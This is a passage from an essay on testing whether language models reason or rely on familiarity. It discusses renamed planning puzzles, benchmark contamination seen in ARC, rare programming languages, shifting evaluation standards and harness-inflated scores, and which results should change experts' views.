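Another way to remove familiarity is to change only the words. In a renamed version of Blocks World, "pick up" might become "praise" and "stack" might become "forgive", while the rules stay the same. The new names make no difference to an ordinary planning program, but a model that relied on having read about blocks should do much worse.

This test was useful while models failed it, but Gemini 3.0 Pro, from November 2025, solved disguised versions too. A skeptic can reply that the model matched each disguised problem to the original and used a memorized method. Recognizing a known problem under strange names is part of a programmer's job, so the result deserves some credit either way.

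Renaming can't show whether a model can search, because the easy recipe still works once the model has recovered the original problem. Changing a rule, as in the version with pile heights, would break the recipe but keep the vocabulary the same. A benchmark that tested the two changes separately could show whether a model failed because of the unfamiliar words or the new rule.

### Contamination

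Random SAT formulas are practically impossible to memorize, but on most benchmarks a model may have seen the tasks before. Chollet and colleagues found a sign of this when they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colors, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the benchmark's color code. They conclude that a private test set is no longer enough protection. If the hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones, training can prepare a model for them even if it has never seen them.

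Sharma and Chopra rely on the scarcity of code in some programming languages. GitHub lists about 685,000 projects labeled Python, 2,028 labeled Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like plays. They add that nobody has a commercial reason to train a model on such rare languages. That argument weakens once a well-known benchmark uses them, because developers then have a reason to want high scores, and published solutions end up in the training data.

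The safest way to control for familiarity is to write new kinds of task after the model's release and compare its scores on old and new tasks. If a model solves 90% of the published puzzles and 85% of equally hard new ones, familiarity explains little of its success. If it solves only 30% of the new ones, familiarity explains most of it.

### Standards that move

Sotala wrote that if future models solved all the published failure cases, this would be "zero evidence" that they could reach AGI. Sotala argued that developers could easily train models on those particular tasks, so we should expect the models to succeed whether or not they had learned to generalize.

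Passing published tasks is weak evidence that a model generalizes well, because a model that had merely practiced them could also pass. Suppose a model that generalizes well would pass 95% of the time and one that had merely practiced would pass 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass then multiplies the odds of good generalization by only 1.06, which a skeptic can reasonably dismiss. On new tasks of the same type, the two might pass 90% and 20% of the time. A pass would then multiply the odds by 4.5, which is too much for a skeptic to reasonably dismiss.

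Sotala named things that would change the assessment, including a return to steady gains in generalization from larger models. Sotala was initially 70% confident that reasoning models wouldn't alter the overall picture, but lowered that to at most 30% after a discussion with readers.

ARC-AGI's standard is openly meant to change, with a new version after each success, because Chollet thinks AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027 and will test the invention of new ideas. If ordinary people can't do its tasks either, it will no longer fit Chollet's criterion and will instead compare models with humanity's inventors, as Marcus did.

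Defenders can change the standard too. When a model scores 70%, they can look for a harness that raises the score to 100%, then treat the higher figure as the model's true ability. This is sometimes right, for example when the harness only stops the model from losing its own reasoning. It is much less convincing when the harness adds a search procedure that engineers wrote. It would be harder for either side to change the standard if both agreed on the tools, problem sizes and human comparison before the test.

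### Results that should change minds

Believers in learned prediction should become less confident if models released over the next year or two still encode problems with new rules well for a solver but fail to write even a simple search for a puzzle that no solver covers. The same applies if models given ample room to write fail small versions that most programmers solve on paper, or if training on ten new rules doesn't improve performance on the next ten.

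The view that engineers must build in search would be less plausible if a model with no search procedure in its design could work through small versions of new puzzles in its chain of thought about as reliably as trained people do. Building tools unprompted would be weaker evidence against that view, since its defenders can say that the search then happens in the program. That evidence would be stronger if the model also caught missing rules in encodings that someone else wrote. Repeated success with new rules would refute most of the claim that training can't produce search.

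Nobody should change their view because a model fails on large formulas without tools, or because it gets a perfect score when given a solver and a finished formula. Someone who holds that search is part of the definition of intelligence can also accept any of these results, because that claim is about the meaning of a word. They would say that a model that solved every new puzzle by searching had met the definition.
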